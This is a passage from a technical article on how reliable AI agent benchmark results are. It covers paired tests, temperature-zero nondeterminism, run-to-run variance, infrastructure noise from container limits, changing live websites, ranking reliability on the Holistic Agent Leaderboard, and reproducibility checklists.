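| Only B solves | 2 | 20 |
| Neither solves | 38 | 20 |
| Standard error of A's lead | 3.6 points | 7.0 points |
| Probability of so uneven a split by chance | 0.013 | 0.20 |

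The last row shows McNemar's test, which treats each task that only one agent solves as a coin toss. In the middle column, A solved 12 of the 14 such tasks, which is good evidence that A is better. In the right-hand column, the split is 30 to 20, which is weak evidence. A reader who has only the two agents' totals can't tell these cases apart, so a leaderboard needs to publish the result of every task.

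### Chance in the model's output

A model can give different outputs for the same input even at temperature zero, the setting AgentBench uses, where it always picks the most probable next token. This happens because computers round numbers, and the order of additions affects the rounding. A computer that kept three significant figures would add 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right and get 100, since 100.4 rounds down each time. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 101. In a real system, the order can depend on the hardware, on how the software divides the work between processors and on which other requests arrive at the same moment. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

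Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much agents' scores vary when a run is repeated. They ran three open models in two scaffolds on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times at temperature zero and ten times at the temperature each model's developers recommend, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration.

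Two runs at temperature zero show how a small early difference can change the outcome. The agent, built on Qwen3-32B, had to add a method to a Django class called Paginator. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens. The agent then planned to search for the class in one run and to check Django's source code in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, looked at the code more carefully and succeeded.

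Temperature zero delayed the point at which runs diverged but did not make scores steadier. In the researchers' own scaffold, nano-agent, the standard deviation over ten runs rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points for Qwen3-32B and from 1.1 to 1.6 for Devstral-2, and stayed at 1.0 for DeepSWE-preview. A standard deviation from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter, so the increases may be due to chance. DeepSWE-preview also averaged only 20.4% at temperature zero, compared with 31.4% at its recommended temperature, so an evaluator who chose zero for repeatability would have recorded much worse performance.

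This run-to-run variation is already part of the standard error given earlier, so the two shouldn't be added. If pᵢ is the agent's chance of solving task i and p is the average over all tasks, then

p(1 − p) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ

An agent's benchmark score varies with chance in each run and with the choice of tasks. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in nano-agent at its recommended temperature. With 500 tasks, the standard error from both sources together is 2.2 points, while the scores from ten runs had a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Variance is the square of these figures, so chance in the runs accounts for only about a quarter of the total variance. Averaging many runs removes that quarter but leaves the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

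A developer who only wants to know whether a change helped on these 500 tasks can ignore the choice of tasks. The number of runs that each version needs is then about

runs = 2σ² (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the improvement to detect. The constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real improvement. With σ = 1.5 points, the median in the experiment, an improvement of 5 points needs two runs, 2 points needs nine and 1 point needs 36, as Bjarnason and colleagues report. Smaller benchmarks need more. With 50 similar tasks instead of 500, σ would be about 4.7 points, and even a 5-point improvement would need 15 runs.

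Scores in AgentBench's environments vary similarly between runs. Zhang and colleagues, who developed AgentRL, ran every model they tested themselves four times. The standard deviations ranged from 0.3 points, for two models on the database tasks, to 4.1, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the operating-system tasks and DeepSeek-R1 on the household tasks. On the operating-system tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 36.5% and GPT-5 34.5%. Counting only variation between runs, the standard error of that two-point difference is about 2.1 points, so the order of the two models could well be due to chance. AgentRL's gains from training are far larger than this variation.

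### The machine

Rerunning an agent on the same computer doesn't reveal errors that the computer causes. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* gives an example from Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends how much memory and processing power each task should have. Anthropic's cluster gave each container exactly those amounts and killed it as soon as it exceeded them. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of such errors, and Anthropic's scores didn't match the official leaderboard, whose computers let containers exceed those amounts briefly.

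Anthropic then ran the same Claude model with the same scaffold and tasks under six resource limits:

| Limit | Infrastructure errors | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | Within chance variation |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points |

Raising the limit to as much as three times the recommended amount mostly prevented crashes in attempts that would have failed anyway. Beyond that, errors fell by another 1.6 points but success rose by almost 4, so fewer crashes can't explain the whole gain. The higher limit also let the agent use approaches that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of Python packages, and under the strict limit the container runs out of memory before they have written any code. Other models write the calculation themselves without the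 packages. The limit therefore partly determines which model scores higher.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points over 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic saw an effect in the same direction across several Claude models but has not rigorously tested other companies' models. It also noticed, but did not measure, that success rates changed with the time of day, probably because its model service responds more slowly when it is busy and agents then run out of time.

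Anthropic recommends that benchmarks guarantee each container a set amount of memory and kill it only if it exceeds a higher limit. It also recommends that readers distrust leads of less than three points unless the set-ups match. The memory advice is easy to follow, but the three-point rule is too lenient for small benchmarks, where the choice of tasks alone can produce a larger difference.

Technical problems can also change which tasks count toward a score. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks because of infrastructure problems. An agent that solved 334 of the 477 would score 70.0%. Its score on all 500 could range over 4.6 points, from 66.8% if it failed every missing task to 71.4% if it solved them all.

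### Scaffolds, websites and models that change

Commercial scaffolds make results harder to repeat because their developers keep updating them. Epoch AI accepts this drawback because measuring what the best agents can do requires products such as Claude Code. Evaluators can at least record the version they used and, if the scaffold is open, keep a copy of its code.

OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks on real operating systems, uses live websites for some of its browser tasks, so its results can change when the sites do. If a site moves a page or renames a button, the agent may be unable to finish the task, or the grader may look for something that no longer exists. In their audit for the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, Zhu and colleagues found that such changes had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks and understated one agent's score on the 46 by 28 points. Since 13 is 28% of 46, an agent loses that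 much only if it would otherwise have passed all 13. Over the full 369 tasks, the 13 broken tasks can lower a score by at most 3.5 points.

Researchers have responded by leaving out tasks, which makes their scores hard to compare. *Beyond Success and Failure* (2026) reports results on 222 of OSWorld's 369 tasks. It excludes the Chrome tasks because of an unreliable network connection, and the tasks that combine several programs because many need files from an outside site. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) uses 361 tasks from the corrected version, OSWorld-Verified. It also uses all 108 tasks in the newer OSWorld 2.0, while *RSIAgent* (2026) covers the 82 that work offline. *RSIAgent* also counts one task as a failure because its set-up failed, which can lower a score by up to 1.2 points.

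Results on the same benchmark can even use different scoring rules. On OSWorld 2.0, the largest NorthCUA model scored 30.6 when only fully completed tasks counted and 66.8 with partial credit. All these reports explain their choices, but a leaderboard that copied only the numbers would mix scores that aren't comparable.

Companies sometimes point a name such as "gpt-4o" to a newer model without announcing it, so two papers may report results for different models under the same name. Moghadasi and Ghaderi therefore ask for the date of each run, though the date is only useful if the company keeps a public list of changes. Once a company withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can repeat the test, and HELM's maintainers expect parts of HELM to stop working for this reason.

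### How reliable the rankings are

A ranking can hold up even when individual scores move. Hardy and colleagues used 29,923 attempts from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) to estimate how well its rankings would survive a change of tasks, scaffolds or benchmarks. The attempts cover 54 models, 13 scaffolds and 1,117 tasks from nine benchmarks. (A model with two reasoning settings counts as two models.)

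Their method, generalizability theory, comes from educational testing, where it helps to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions and the strictness of the examiner. For agents, they write the log-odds of success as a sum:

log( P / (1 − P) ) = baseline + benchmark + task + model + scaffold + interactions

An interaction is an advantage that depends on a combination, such as a model that does unusually well in one scaffold. The analysis estimates how much each term varies:

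| Source of variation | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Task | 32.8% |
| Benchmark | 25.9% |
| Unexplained, including chance | 23.6% |
| Task and scaffold together | 5.2% |
| Model | 3.3% |
| Benchmark and scaffold together | 2.6% |
| Scaffold | 2.0% |
| Benchmark and model together | 2.0% |
| Other interactions | 2.7% |

These shares are averages from a quick version of the analysis, which the researchers repeated with each model left out in turn. The model's share stayed between 2.8% and 3.6%.

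A share of 3.3% looks alarmingly small, but it doesn't mean that the choice of model hardly matters. A hard task lowers every model's chances, and if all the models attempt it, the effect cancels out of the comparison, much as it does in a paired test. The ranking suffers only from chance and from interactions that involve the model. For one benchmark with t tasks and s scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of models is

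R = V(model) / [ V(model) + V(task–model)/t + V(scaffold–model)/s + V(rest)/(ts) ]

where V is the variance of each term. R is 1 if the ranking reflects only lasting differences between models, and close to 0 if it reflects almost none.

More tasks don't always help, because adding them doesn't shrink the formula's term for scaffolds. Suppose the four variances are 1, 2, 1 and 3.3. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, R is 0.64. Ten times as many tasks raise it only to 0.66, and no number of tasks can raise it above 0.67. With 50 tasks and six scaffolds, R is 0.82.

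The estimates for HAL follow this pattern:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Reliability of model ranking | With unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| GAIA | 165 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| USACO | 307 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The airline tasks would gain the most of the nine benchmarks, but only about 0.10. CORE-Bench Hard ranks models far more reliably with 45 tasks than Online Mind2Web does with 300. In Online Mind2Web, the order of the Claude and OpenAI models depends heavily on the scaffold. Rankings of particular model–scaffold pairs are much more reliable, because the scaffold is then part of what the benchmark ranks.

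The values for individual benchmarks are rough because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds. On USACO, 12 of the 13 models ran in only one scaffold, so the data show little about the effect of changing it. Reliability also depends on which models are being ranked, since nearly equal models are hard to order even with an excellent benchmark. HAL rarely repeats an attempt under the same conditions, so the analysis can't separate run-to-run chance from the rest of the unexplained variation.

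Hardy and colleagues recommend spreading tasks over several benchmarks when ranking models on agent tasks in general. They project that dividing the same number of tasks among all nine benchmarks would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. When they drew 15 tasks at random from each benchmark, the evaluation cost 82% less, and the ranking had an average correlation of 0.93 with the full one. This would be enough to tell strong models from weak ones, but in about one draw in six the top model differed from the one in the full ranking.

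A benchmark can rank models reliably and still give unreliable scores. For example, easier tasks can raise every model's score by ten points without changing the ranking. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were always less reliable than rankings, and on several benchmarks their reliability was near zero. HAL may therefore help a company decide which of two agents is better, but it is a poor basis for a rule such as "deploy any agent that scores above 80%".

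### What another group needs to know

Moghadasi and Ghaderi hold that a report has to describe the agent run, which consists of the model together with its scaffold, environment, stopping rule and grader. In May 2026 they published a list of five fields, each scored 1 if disclosed, 0.5 if partly disclosed and 0 if absent. AgentBench had the highest average of the eight agent benchmarks they checked, at 0.70.

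| Field | What to record | AgentBench |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Version, subset, number of tasks, grader version | 1 |
| Scaffold and environment | Scaffold version, prompt, tools, stopping rule, exact environment | 0.5 |
| Model settings | Model, software that runs it, temperature, attempts per task, date | 1 |
| Cost | Tokens, tool calls, time, dollars | 0 |
| Failures | Number of each type, linked to tasks | 1 |

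AgentBench lost half a point because its paper, like the other seven, doesn't identify the exact container image (the packaged copy of the environment's software). Several papers give a tag, such as "latest", but maintainers can later attach the same tag to a different image. Adding a one-line digest would identify the exact image, because a digest is a fingerprint computed from the image's contents and changes whenever they do.

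The eight agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four older question sets averaged 0.66. Without the scaffold field, which doesn't apply to question sets, the agent average would fall to 0.36, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that this field pulls the average down. Cost makes a bigger difference, because none of the eight reported its test costs. The averages are rough, since one person did all the scoring and some decisions were close. AgentBench got full marks for its model settings, although its paper gives neither the date of the runs nor the software that ran the open models.

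The list also omits memory and processor limits, which changed Anthropic's scores by up to six points. A digest doesn't specify these limits because it describes only the software. The list also leaves out the outcome of every task, which a paired test requires.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi found no false statements in the twelve papers, only omissions. They therefore want the evaluation harness to write the record automatically. For two open-source agent tools, they supply additions of about 30 lines of code that write it at the end of each run. A separate program checks that the fields are present and correctly formatted, but not whether the values are plausible, so it would accept a temperature of 999.

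Published trajectories are useful even when nobody can rerun the agent. With HAL's logs, for example, other researchers can apply a corrected grader, look for leaked answers or compare two agents task by task, even if the agents' models have been withdrawn. But a trajectory can't show what the agent would have done if a command had failed or a page had looked different.

### Frozen websites and live ones

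The Agentic Benchmark Checklist tells designers to freeze the environment when they release a benchmark and to avoid live websites. AgentBench's simulated shop works this way, and so does REAL, which *UI-CUBE* (2025) describes as a set of 112 tasks on replicas of 11 websites. Everyone who runs such a benchmark gets the same pages, and the grader can check the final state directly.

Requiring repeatable results rules out some important tasks. *OSUniverse* (2025), a benchmark of desktop tasks, acknowledges that many useful jobs, such as searching for flights or accommodation, can't have a fixed correct answer. A replica of an airline's site can test whether an agent fills in the form correctly, but it won't simulate the last cheap seat being sold while the agent compares prices unless its designers included that.

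Frozen sites also make agents look more robust than they are. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers made small, realistic changes to the content, server, network traffic or displayed page of websites they controlled. They left the instruction and the grading rule alone, and a competent person could still finish every task. Agents failed many of the tasks they had completed on the original sites.

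Adding deliberate changes to a frozen environment keeps most of the benefit of freezing, because anyone can rerun the original and changed versions and compare them in pairs. But it covers only the changes that somebody thought to include. This method seems the best choice for ranking agents, since a live site can change between one agent's test and the next. A company about to deploy an agent should also try it on the live sites it will use, and test all the candidates over the same few days so they see the same pages.
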